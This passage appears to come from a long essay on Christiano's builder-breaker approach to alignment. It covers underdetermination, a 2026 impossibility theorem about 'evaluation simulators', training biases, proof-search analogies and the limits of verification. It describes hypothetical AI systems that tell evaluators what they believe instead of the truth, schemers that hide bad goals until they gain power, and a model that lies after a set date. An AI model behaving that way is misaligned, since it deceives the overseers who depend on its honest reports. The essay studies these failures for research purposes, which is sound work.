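Shah offered his template to find out what Christiano's rules excluded, not to judge proposals. If someone does use it to judge a proposal, the charge of unfalsifiability is correct, because the template fits every proposal and every observation, so nothing a builder does could count against it.

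The objection is much less convincing against the game itself, because the two sides make different kinds of claims. A single plausible failure story is enough to falsify the claim that a proposal has none. Finding such a story would also confirm the claim that one exists, but no unsuccessful search can refute that claim. In Christiano's method, the builder defends the falsifiable claim and the breaker tries to falsify it. The breaker's individual stories can also turn out to be wrong, and Christiano has withdrawn at least one after finding a contradiction in it.

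The cookie comparison shows why a failure story shouldn't be treated as a forecast. A poisoning plot is consistent with the cookies, which makes it plausible in Christiano's sense, but that is no reason to refuse a cookie. The human simulator has somewhat more support, because the SmartVault's training rewards it at least as much as the direct translator, whereas offices don't reward employees for poisoning people. This still doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator, and it remains hard in general to choose between hypotheses that fit the same evidence.

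Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, accepts that nobody can now test whether advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, but points out that the same is true of military forecasts about a war with China and of nuclear deterrence theory. Masley also argues that AI safety isn't unscientific in the sense that perpetual motion machines are, because it doesn't break a basic law of science.

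This is a good reason not to dismiss an untestable forecast, but it isn't a reason to be confident in one. A commenter in an earlier argument over the same charge suggested being suspicious of anyone who is very sure of a claim that is practically impossible to check. Another thought that a good forecast of disaster should usually include some predictions about what will happen first. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even without knowing its color. These are reasonable demands to make of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are very confident. A breaker who claims only that a story is consistent isn't making a forecast, and so needs to meet only a lower standard.

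Experiments can help a breaker meet this standard. A commenter on a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that if a person can work out how a model might deceive its trainers, that is reason to worry about more capable models, even if current ones can't do it. The commenter added that when researchers produce such behavior in the laboratory, critics dismiss the setup as artificial. An artificial setup is weak evidence that a failure will happen in ordinary use, but it can still show that the failure is possible.

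## The argument from unlimited hypotheses that fit the evidence

The human simulator passes the SmartVault's training because it correctly answers every question that people can check. It is only one rival to the system the developers want, and a breaker might argue that there are countless others, so no amount of testing could rule them all out. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, when the available evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about cases nobody has observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each can't have bought six oranges, but might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

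Applied to an AI system, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training and testing give developers a finite number of observations of the system.
2. Many hypotheses about what the system has learned, perhaps infinitely many, fit all of these observations.
3. Some of these hypotheses lead to harm in cases nobody has observed.
4. Each harmful hypothesis is a failure story.
5. So the failure stories never run out, however long the developers go on testing.

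The philosopher Marcus Arvan used an argument like this to conclude that alignment researchers are attempting the impossible. His opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), compared two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over them at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything the model did before that date fits both rules.

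The date has passed and no AI system seized power, so that rule has been eliminated. But a breaker can change the date to 2027 or any later year, so waiting eliminates these rules one at a time and will never eliminate them all. Whether anything else could eliminate them all together depends on what the developers know about the system, and in a small enough example the rules can be counted.

### Four sensors and sixteen cases

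Suppose four sensors surround the SmartVault's pedestal. Each reports 1 if it detects the diamond and 0 if it doesn't, and developers train a small network to predict whether the diamond is there. They want it to output yes if at least three sensors report 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible readings, from 0000 to 1111.

The developers check ten of the sixteen readings, and the network is right every time. They haven't checked 1000, 0110, 1010, 1100, 1101 or 1110. The network could answer yes or no to each of these six, so 2⁶ = 64 functions fit the evidence. One is the function the developers want, and the other 63 give a wrong answer to at least one of the six. Each further check halves the number of functions that fit, and once all sixteen are checked, only one is left. With 100 sensors there would be about 10³⁰ readings, far too many to check.

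Now suppose the developers know that the network's answer depends only on how many sensors report 1. They might know this because they built the network so that its first stage adds up the four signals and passes on only the total. The total can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the ten readings they checked include every one of these. The answers to those ten readings therefore determine the answers to the other six, so exactly one function is left.

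The number of checks matters less than which readings the developers check and what they know about the network:

| Readings checked | Functions that fit, with no assumption | Functions that fit if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|
| Five, one for each total | 2,048 | 1 |
| Ten, including every total | 64 | 1 |
| Fifteen, all except 1111 | 2 | 2 |

If the labels are right, a breaker facing the middle row can attack only the assumption about the total. For example, one sensor's connection might come loose after the tests, so the first stage no longer counts it. The assumption also has to be about the network itself, because even if the correct answer depends only on the total, an ordinary trained network might have learned to treat the third sensor differently from the others.

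The same reasoning works for infinitely many cases. Suppose we know that a system's answer to a string of 0s and 1s, of any length, depends only on whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Then its answers to "0" and "1" determine its answers to all other strings. Without that knowledge, infinitely many functions would fit any finite set of tests.

A function can also be wrong without being dangerous. Suppose the only dangerous mistake is to report that the diamond is there when at most one sensor detects it. Of the six unchecked readings, only the reading 1000 could lead to that mistake, and 32 of the 64 functions make it. If the developers check that reading and the network correctly answers no, 32 functions still fit. Of these, 31 are wrong somewhere, but none is dangerous. The builder then has no failure stories left to answer, even though the evidence doesn't show which of the 32 functions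 the network computes.

### Fitting the evidence and being supported by it

Philosophers of science often explain underdetermination with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that each new point eliminates infinitely many of them and still leaves infinitely many. But anyone who knows that the curve is a straight line needs only two points to identify it. The entry also cautions that scientists rarely test their basic theories by fitting curves to points, so the comparison by itself establishes little about science.

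Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, examined the much stronger thesis that every scientific theory has a rival that all possible evidence supports equally well. Norton considered this little more than speculation, partly because evidence can fit two theories equally well and still support one of them more. For example, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argued that this can happen when only one of the theories follows from a more general theory that has other evidence in its favor. Similarly, if developers understood why a hundred similar networks had learned one rule, that would support the hypothesis that the next network had learned it too, even if that network's own test results also fit a rival rule.

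However, the breaker doesn't need the strong thesis, because the rival only has to fit the evidence developers have when they decide to rely on the system. Evidence that distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator may arrive only after the diamond is gone.

Underdetermination can matter less when it is permanent. Newton's physics makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no experiment could distinguish these hypotheses and no engineer has to worry about which is true. Likewise, a rival hypothesis about an AI system is dangerous only if its being true would change what happens.

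Arvan's rule about lying after a certain date does make a difference. It resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if examined before some future time and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". According to Norton, the broad form of the puzzle is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, which applies to every inference from the past to the future, including the inference that bread will continue to be nourishing.

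The argument from dates is too general to count against alignment in particular. Arvan thinks we can get acceptable behavior from AI only the way societies get it from people, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad conduct. But a person's record of obeying the law also fits the hypothesis that they will obey it until 2030 and then stop. If such hypotheses made alignment impossible, they would make policing impossible too.

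Arvan's better argument, in the same article, is that a system with bad goals would do best to hide them until it had enough power. This gives a reason for its behavior to change, which is worth taking seriously even if the change could happen on only one date. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and many of his colleagues make a similar demand in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they won't suspend belief in a theory merely because it might have an equally good rival, and want somebody to produce a convincing one.

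### Testing a threshold

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents the limits of testing as a theorem and illustrates it with a simple system. The system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a hidden threshold and 0 otherwise. Agarwal counts the system as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the possible numbers, which means its threshold is at most 0.05.

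A system with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned, and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. They give different outputs only for numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. If a tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems output 1 every time. A tester who refuses to pass any misaligned system must then reject both, along with every other aligned system. More generally, n tests leave a gap between neighboring test points that is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds lies in the middle of that gap, the tester has to reject every aligned system with a threshold in the gap, which is a range at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide.

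But the tester doesn't have to use those nine numbers. A tester who knows that the boundary is at 0.05 can try 0.05. If the output is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the threshold is 0.05 or higher and the tester rejects the system, which is a mistake only if the threshold is exactly 0.05. This one test correctly classifies every other system in an infinite family, because the tester knows that each system has a single threshold. Agarwal's calculation is still correct, since it assumes the boundary is in the worst position for whatever tests the tester has chosen. Someone who could look inside the system and read its threshold wouldn't need to run any tests.

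Agarwal's general theorem assumes that for any finite set of tests, an aligned system and a misaligned one could give identical results. Agarwal defends this assumption by arguing that a definition of alignment without it would reduce alignment to passing a test, and so would certify systems that behave arbitrarily everywhere else. The argument is right if the systems could compute anything. It doesn't apply to the network that adds up its sensors, where five tests also determine its output for the eleven untested readings. Agarwal also leaves room for more limited guarantees. Existing tools can quickly prove some properties of a network for all inputs within a bounded range, though the proofs don't extend to inputs outside it.

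### The impossibility theorem of June 2026

To use underdetermination against a serious alignment proposal, a breaker needs a rival hypothesis that real training might fail to eliminate. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved that, under exactly stated conditions, a large class of training methods does not eliminate such a rival.

They describe the AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. The variables include facts about the world, the AI's decisions, and the rewards it gets in training. In their main example, an AI reads a weather report containing the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers a question. Arrows run from the three measurements to the answer because the AI sees them, and from sunshine to the measurements because sunshine affects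 them. But nobody has measured the sunshine, so the developers can't compare the AI's answers with it, and no arrow runs from sunshine to the reward.

The diagram also represents changes in circumstances, such as the AI receiving reports from a hotter country, or the wind gauge jamming so that it always shows "no wind". In this framework, an agent is anything that has a policy for each such change, and it is *robustly capable* if each policy earns the highest possible expected reward. An agent that is robustly capable only in the circumstances covered by training might do badly elsewhere.

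Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the true answer. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate can be honest and still make a wrong call. But if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. They proved this for almost all diagrams of a certain simple type. This helps the builder, because rewarding true answers also rewards honesty.

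The same behavior in training can serve more than one goal. Let U be the reward the developers use, and V some other goal. The training environment is *ambiguous* between them if U and V have exactly the same best policies in every circumstance covered by training. The two goals *diverge substantially* if, in some circumstance outside training, every policy that is best for V does very badly according to U.

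Lemma 1 of the paper concerns any training strategy that might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, then the strategy might produce an agent that pursues V once it leaves training. The proof is short:

1. Consider an agent that does what is best for V in all circumstances.
2. In training, whatever is best for V is also best for U, so this agent earns the highest possible reward.
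3. It is therefore one of the agents that the strategy might produce.
4. In the circumstance where the goals diverge, it does very badly according to U.

For a system that answers questions, U can stand for giving the true answer and V for giving the answer the evaluator believes. An agent that pursues V is an *evaluation simulator*, a more general name for the human simulator, since the evaluator doesn't have to be human. The paper has two theorems about such agents, one for evaluators who make mistakes during training and one for evaluators who don't.

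By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the evaluator always assumes there was no sun on a rainy day. The agent knows this, and is 80% sure that the sun came out on a particular rainy day. The evaluator will give full marks to "no sun" and none to the honest answer. If the evaluator instead got a random 5% of questions wrong, the agent couldn't predict which ones, so honest answers would still score highest.

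This theorem holds for almost all diagrams that have one decision and one reward and meet two further conditions. First, no single policy can be best in all circumstances. Second, the agent's answer must affect the reward without first changing something else in the world.

Theorem 5.2 is the impossibility result itself, and it covers evaluators who are perfect during training. It has four conditions:

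- The agent earns its reward by giving the answer that the evaluator thinks most probable.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the circumstances covered by training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some circumstance outside training.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that it might produce any of them for all the developers know.

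Under these conditions, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. While the evaluator is always right, the two give the same answers and earn the same reward. When the evaluator is wrong, the honest answer scores 1 for truth and 0 for agreement with the evaluator, and the simulator's answer scores the reverse. The two goals are therefore ambiguous in training and diverge outside it, so the claim follows from Lemma 1.

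### What the theorem proves

The theorem shows that perfect feedback isn't enough for certainty if training is indifferent in this sense. It doesn't show that training will produce a dishonest system, or how likely that is, and the probability could be one in two or one in a billion.

The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth condition. If any capable agent might come out of training, and one capable agent is dishonest, then obviously a dishonest agent might come out. It is less obvious that an agent can be dishonest while being fully capable and getting perfect marks. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state their result more broadly, for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behavior. But a training algorithm could use only behavior and still tend to produce honest agents, in which case it wouldn't be indifferent.

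Indifference also depends on what the developers know. If a training algorithm favored honest agents but nobody knew this, it would still count as indifferent. The developers might end up with an honest system, but they would have no good reason to trust it.

The theorem is in one respect stronger than the breaker's original story about the SmartVault, in which the reporter has to translate the predictor's variables into human ones. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables and that every question has a clear meaning. The simulator is still possible under these easier assumptions, so a builder who solved the translation problem would still have to deal with it.

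The theorem also needs only one rival hypothesis. A failure story survives as long as the particular hypothesis behind it does, however many others remain. If a builder eliminated every harmful hypothesis except the evaluation simulator, infinitely many would be gone, but the breaker could still tell the same failure story. Eliminating only the simulator would end that story, although others might remain.

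Large numbers of hypotheses are sometimes surprisingly easy to deal with. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant's standard for learning, "probably approximately correct", accepts a small error and a small risk of a larger one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* describes this standard as influential among computer scientists studying learning. If there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each is wrong in more than 1% of cases, the chance that a given one passes 70,000 random tests is below 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰. The chance that at least one of them passes is therefore less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

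This guarantee requires correct labels, and tests drawn at random from the cases the system will meet in use. It doesn't cover the evaluation simulator, because the developers can't label the questions the simulator gets wrong and so leave them out. Even if they could include them, a system with a 1% error rate might make all its errors on questions about stolen diamonds.

### Ways to remove the surviving rival

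The conditions of Theorem 5.2 suggest that one option for a builder is to improve the evaluator until it makes no mistakes in any circumstance the system will meet. The simulator would then be harmless, because the evaluator's beliefs would always be true. New instruments sometimes make this possible. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope. But Friedl and colleagues expect that developers will probably never be able to observe everything they want to ask about.

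The builder could also look inside the network. Two systems that give the same answers in training may compute them differently, so a method that examines the computation could reward one and penalize the other. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback based on a network's internals in future work.

The argument from unlimited hypotheses starts from the premise that developers have only finitely many observations. This understates what they know, because they also have every parameter of the finished network. Together with the software and hardware, the parameters determine what the network does with every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. The evidence therefore determines which function the network computes, though people may be unable to work out what that function does. Arvan objects that research on a network's internals also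 relies on a tiny sample of the situations the network could face. This is a fair objection to labeling a part of the network by watching when it becomes active, but not to deriving the network's behavior from its parameters, which would cover all situations at once if anybody could do it for a large network.

The remaining option is to show that training favors the honest system. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, made the general case that training strongly favors some systems over others. They were arguing against the claim that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that pretend to be aligned while pursuing their own goals, because there are many more possible schemers than honest systems.

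They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should hardly ever learn anything useful. Researchers had trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that give the right answer to all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong. Yet the network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen.

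Networks can also learn the bad functions. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on everything else. These networks scored nearly perfectly in training and no better than chance on new examples. With ordinary training, the same kind of network scored 98.5% on new examples. So bad functions can exist in huge numbers, fit all the training data, and still be very unlikely to result from ordinary training.

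Networks tend to learn regular patterns instead of arbitrary ones, as Belrose and Pope emphasize. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that misalignment is probable just because misaligned functions are numerous. It helps less against the human simulator, because what a person would believe after watching a video is also a regular pattern. A preference for regular patterns would eliminate a rule that starts lying on an arbitrary date, but a builder couldn't infer from it whether training would find the direct translator or the human simulator.

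Evidence about what training favors also counts for less under Christiano's consistency standard. Even if training produced the human simulator only once in a million attempts, the failure story would still count against the proposal until the builder showed that training can't produce the simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes one attempt to give training a favorable bias. During training, developers vary the quality of the oversight and tell the language model how good it is. In use, they tell the model that an ideal evaluator will judge its answer. They hope it will then draw on what it knows about how such an evaluator would judge. There is some evidence that models have knowledge their answers don't reveal. For example, researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true.

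A breaker could answer that the model was trained only with fallible evaluators. It might have learned that "ideal" means an evaluator who knows the truth, or one who is slightly more careful than the best evaluator in training. If both interpretations fit every training example, the builder needs some further reason to expect the model to learn the right one.

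## The comparison with searching for a proof

When a breaker can't think of a failure story, one may still exist. But logicians can search for counterexamples in a way that sometimes ends in a proof that there are none. If people could search for failure stories in the same way, they might exhaust the stories even if there were infinitely many.

### A search that can end in a proof

Logicians call the method a semantic tableau. The Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth introduced it in the 1950s, and the textbook chapter *Validity Testing* describes it as a rule-based attempt to construct a counterexample. A counterexample to an inference is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. An inference is valid if it has no counterexample.

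Suppose p stands for "the diamond is in the vault" and q for "the camera shows a diamond". From p and "if p then q", a guard infers q. A counterexample would have to make p, "if p then q" and "not q" all true, so the search goes like this:

1. Write down p, "if p then q" and "not q".
2. "If p then q" can be true only if p is false or q is true. Split the search into two branches, adding "not p" to one and q to the other.
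3. One branch now contains both p and "not p". This is a contradiction, so close the branch.
4. The other branch contains both q and "not q", so close it too.

No branches remain open, so there is no counterexample and the inference is valid.

Now suppose the guard infers p from q and "if p then q". The search starts with q, "if p then q" and "not p", and splits in the same way. This time neither branch contains a contradiction, and there is nothing left to break down. Both branches describe the same counterexample, in which the camera shows a diamond that isn't there, as in the breaker's original story about tampering with the camera.

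Closing a branch can eliminate many situations at once. With 20 further facts, each true or false, there would be 2²² = 4,194,304 possible situations, but the guard's first inference would still need only two branches. Fitting explains in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a handbook on tableaus, that each branch only partially describes a situation. Closing one is therefore a covering argument for every situation that fits the description, and the splitting rule ensures that the two branches leave no situation out.

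### When the search never ends

The guard's searches had to stop, because each step replaced a sentence with shorter ones. But sentences about "everybody" and "somebody" can keep a search going. Whenever the search introduces a new person, the logician has to apply every sentence about everybody to that person too, which may require another new person.

A slightly simplified version of an example in *Validity Testing* has two premises: everybody loves somebody, and everybody loves whoever their loved ones love. Does it follow that somebody loves themselves? A counterexample would be a group in which both premises are true and nobody loves themselves.

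The search starts with Ann, who must love somebody else, say Bob. Bob must love somebody too. He can't love himself, and he can't love Ann, because Ann loves whoever Bob loves and would then love herself. So Bob loves a third person. For the same reasons, that person can't love anyone mentioned so far, so the search must add a fourth. Every branch that goes back to an earlier person closes, but the branch that always adds a new person grows forever.

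There is a counterexample, but it is infinite. In it, the people are whole numbers and "loves" means "is less than". Every whole number is less than some other number. If a is less than b and b is less than c, then a is less than c. No number is less than itself. A person can quickly see that this counterexample works, but a tableau adds one item at a time and never finishes.

A search can also run forever because its rules are poor. The argument "Everybody loves somebody, so there is somebody whom everybody loves" has a simple counterexample, two people who each love only themselves. According to *Validity Testing*, a search using the basic tableau rules never finds it because those rules introduce a new person whenever a sentence requires somebody. With improved rules, the search tries the existing people first and always finds a finite counterexample if there is one.

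Tableaus are also *complete*, which means that if an inference is valid, the search closes after finitely many steps. This requires the logician to apply the rules fairly, without putting any of them off forever. But while a search is running, there may be no way to tell whether it will end. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no general method identifies all the invalid inferences. Someone who could always tell in advance whether a search would end would have such a method, because they could run the searches that end and declare the other inferences invalid.

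The endless search about Ann and Bob doesn't prove Church and Turing's result. As the lecture notes *The Undecidibility of Polyadic QL* point out, an endless tree shows only a limit of the tree method, and reaching a conclusion about every method takes more work.

Logical sentences can describe a computer program's run in such a way that a certain inference is valid exactly if the program eventually halts. A method that decided validity would then also decide which programs halt. No method can do that for all programs, because someone could write a program that applies the method to itself, then runs forever if the method predicts that it will halt and halts if the method predicts that it will run forever.

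A tableau will always show that there is no counterexample when none exists, but it may never show that there is one. The situation with failure stories is almost the reverse. A breaker can show that a failure story exists by telling it, but nobody has a general way to show that none exists.

### Failure stories as branches

The two searches correspond as follows:

| Tableau | Builder–breaker game |
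|---|---|
| A branch | A failure story |
| Adding a sentence to a branch | Adding a detail to the story |
| A closed branch | A story that someone has shown to be contradictory |
| A finished branch with no contradiction | A plausible failure story |
| A tree with every branch closed | A proof that no plausible failure story exists |

Christiano closed the branch for his story about an AI that simulates the world atom by atom, but he couldn't close the neighboring branch, where the AI uses alien concepts.

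Christiano usually stops adding details before a story is complete if he is convinced that someone could fill in the rest. This is risky because an unfinished branch may still close. *Validity Testing* gives an example from the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Two people are acquainted if each knows the other, and a loner is someone with no acquaintances. A woman who knows all the loners and nobody else sounds unusual but possible.

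If she knows herself, she has an acquaintance and so isn't a loner. If she doesn't know herself, she can't be a loner, because she knows all of them. She must therefore have an acquaintance, who isn't a loner either. In both cases she knows someone who isn't a loner, which contradicts the condition that she knows only loners, so no such woman can exist.

Christiano wrote that once researchers had a proposal they couldn't break, "the game kind of flips around", and they would try to explain why nobody can come up with a failure story. A good explanation might amount to a strong argument that the proposal is secure. Without one, they would have to keep looking for either a failure story or an explanation, while giving more priority to practical work. The tableau method doesn't require this change of task, because the same steps search for a counterexample and build a proof.

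Adam Shimi thought Christiano's method resembled how the computer scientist Nancy Lynch worked on distributed systems, in which several programs run at once and each has information about only part of the system. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) described alternating between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, switching whenever she and her colleagues got stuck. Her intuitions about which would succeed had been wrong about half the time.

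In one case they studied n programs that take turns using a resource and coordinate through a single shared variable. They asked how many values the variable needs to ensure that no program waits forever. They had a proof that, under a technical assumption, it needs at least n/2, and they tried to raise this bound to n. It seemed very unlikely that the programs could share fairly without enough values for each to record its presence. But every attempted proof failed, and the reasons suggested what features a working algorithm would need. They found an algorithm with those features, and it used only about n/2 values.

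The reason an algorithm fails can likewise point toward a proof that every algorithm fails. A breaker might use failure stories this way to reach Christiano's second kind of victory, a general account of why alignment could be impossible. If a builder can't rule out some class of stories, the breaker also knows where to look for that account.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A closed tableau is a proof because the search uses a fixed language and rules that leave out no possible counterexample. The search for failure stories has neither. When a breaker runs out of ideas, there is no guarantee that they have covered every possibility. Some failures may also depend on concepts that people don't have, such as the fact about transistors in the SmartVault game that no human knows.

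Christiano acknowledged part of this difference. A theorist can specify exactly which network of points and lines makes an algorithm slow, but nobody can completely specify a story about the world. He thought this was usually a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out their hard cases in full either. He also noted that before cryptographers had the exact definitions that security proofs require, they told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

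The difference probably matters most after the game flips. Lynch wrote that people may be able to design algorithms without a formal model, but that an impossibility proof "makes no sense at all without rigorous description". For example, Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard proved that two programs can't share a resource fairly through a variable with only two values. The result was simple, but they first had to define progress and fairness and say which actions each program controls.

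Lynch also found it easy to state a problem so strictly that it was impossible for trivial reasons, or so loosely that it had trivial solutions. "No plausible failure story exists" is an impossibility claim too, and a vague definition of plausibility can make it trivially false or true.

Even a precise language would leave some difficulties, because completeness guarantees a proof only for what follows from the stated premises. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for ordinary arithmetic that a computer could list leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. The axioms also hold in number systems with extra elements, and each unprovable truth is false in at least one such system. A tableau for such a statement that starts from the axioms will therefore never close, even though no ordinary number is a counterexample.

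Similarly, a proposal could be safe in the actual world and still have a failure story set in another world that fits everything people know. Under Christiano's consistency standard, the breaker would win, and the builder would have to learn something that rules out that world.

### Why Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof

If tableaus can't guarantee that a builder will succeed, perhaps undecidability guarantees that the builder will fail. The usual argument for this relies on Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what programs compute, not how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine whether each program has it.

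*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI. Suppose a verifier could always determine from any AI system's code whether the system was aligned. Someone could then write a system that runs the verifier on its own code, gives a misaligned answer if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The verdict is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

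Fox (2024) disputes how widely this reasoning applies, arguing in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem can't in general be used to settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained.

But even where the theorem applies, a builder doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It is easy to prove that a program that ignores its input and always prints "no" will never print "yes", although no algorithm can answer the same question for all programs. A builder should avoid programs whose safety nobody can prove, such as one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and does something terrible if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, that program is harmless, but by another of Gödel's results nobody can prove from the axioms that it is harmless.

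Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties. Designers could make infinitely many guaranteed systems this way. In a simple example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its output should be between 0 and 1, but training alone doesn't ensure this. If designers add a final step that clips the output to that range, it will stay there whatever the network has learned.

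More ambitiously, Melo and colleagues propose adding a judge program that checks each answer and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable dummy answer. If the network and the judge always finish running, the combined system gives only answers that the judge accepts. This covering argument applies even to a network that is trying to cause harm. However, they assume that someone has already written a judge that captures human values. In the SmartVault, the judge would have to determine whether the diamond was really there, so the builder would already need to have solved ELK.

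The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. If an agent keeps feeding a model's output back into the model, the agent may never finish, leaving the judge without a final result to check. Melo and colleagues would prevent this by making the whole system halt after a limited number of steps.

Training complicates the reply to Rice's theorem, because the builder chooses a training method and the method determines the network. The builder may then need a proof that covers every network training could produce. If those networks all have a fixed size and always halt, they still aren't arbitrary programs. In principle, a computer could check such a network on every input, but there would usually be far too many inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists results showing that even simple properties of some common kinds of network are very hard to verify in the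 worst case. It acknowledges that this doesn't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that a general AI could rewrite its own code after someone had verified it. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change, and concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have lasting certificates.

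That conclusion doesn't hold for every individual system. Suppose a program rewrites itself each day so that it prints a larger number. Its behavior never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that the program will never print a letter. Developers could also let a system make only changes that come with a proof of safety. The system would miss some safe changes that nobody could prove safe, and Gumbau Mezquita regards such sacrifices as unavoidable.

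The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a similar limit. A builder can accept that limit because one certified program is enough, if it is also useful and cheap enough to compete.

### How often theoretical problems get settled

No general theorem, then, makes the builder's task impossible. Christiano was optimistic partly because, in his experience, people surprisingly often find either a solution to a theoretical problem or a clear obstacle to solving it. He saw something similar in engineering, where people with enough time either improve a machine such as a rocket or learn what limits it. He considered real-world alignment a messy practical problem, but thought the worst-case version was more like a theory problem.

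He had other reasons. Modern machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good in theory and keep working at larger scales, so he thought alignment methods might do the same. He also had a strong intuition that people who really understood a particular technique should be able to use it without producing an AI that deceives them.

Christiano allowed that worst-case alignment might be as hard as P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In November 2026, AI systems settled an algebraic version of that question. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, ad − bc, differs only in a sign, and computers can quickly calculate determinants of any size. In 1979 Leslie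 Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to calculate permanents using additions and multiplications, a claim now known as VP ≠ VNP.

The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that people had long considered this a "warmup" to proving P ≠ NP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of it on November 23. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any fixed power nᵏ, since nᵏ equals exp(k log n).

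The conjecture resembles the claim that a proposal has no failure stories left. There are infinitely many possible methods of calculating permanents, and each was a potential counterexample. For 47 years nobody could find a fast method or show why there wasn't one. The two proofs covered every method at once.

P versus NP itself was still open in early December 2026, 55 years after Stephen Cook's paper introduced it. The journalist 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks a solution still requires new mathematical methods. But researchers have learned something about why P ≠ NP is so hard to prove, which gives them a partial version of Christiano's clear obstacle.

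This record gives Christiano's claim some support, but less than it may appear to. Famous conjectures are a biased sample, because a problem usually needs an exact statement before anyone can count it as settled or unsettled. Worst-case alignment doesn't have one. A solution might also arrive too late to be useful, even though AI systems can now settle some problems that people had failed to settle for decades. AI can't help with alignment in the same way until someone, possibly an AI, states the problem precisely.

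### What a checked proof settles

Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that Lean confirms that the proof establishes the theorem in the code, but can't confirm that this is the theorem people had in mind. People have to check that no definition has changed and no assumption is missing.

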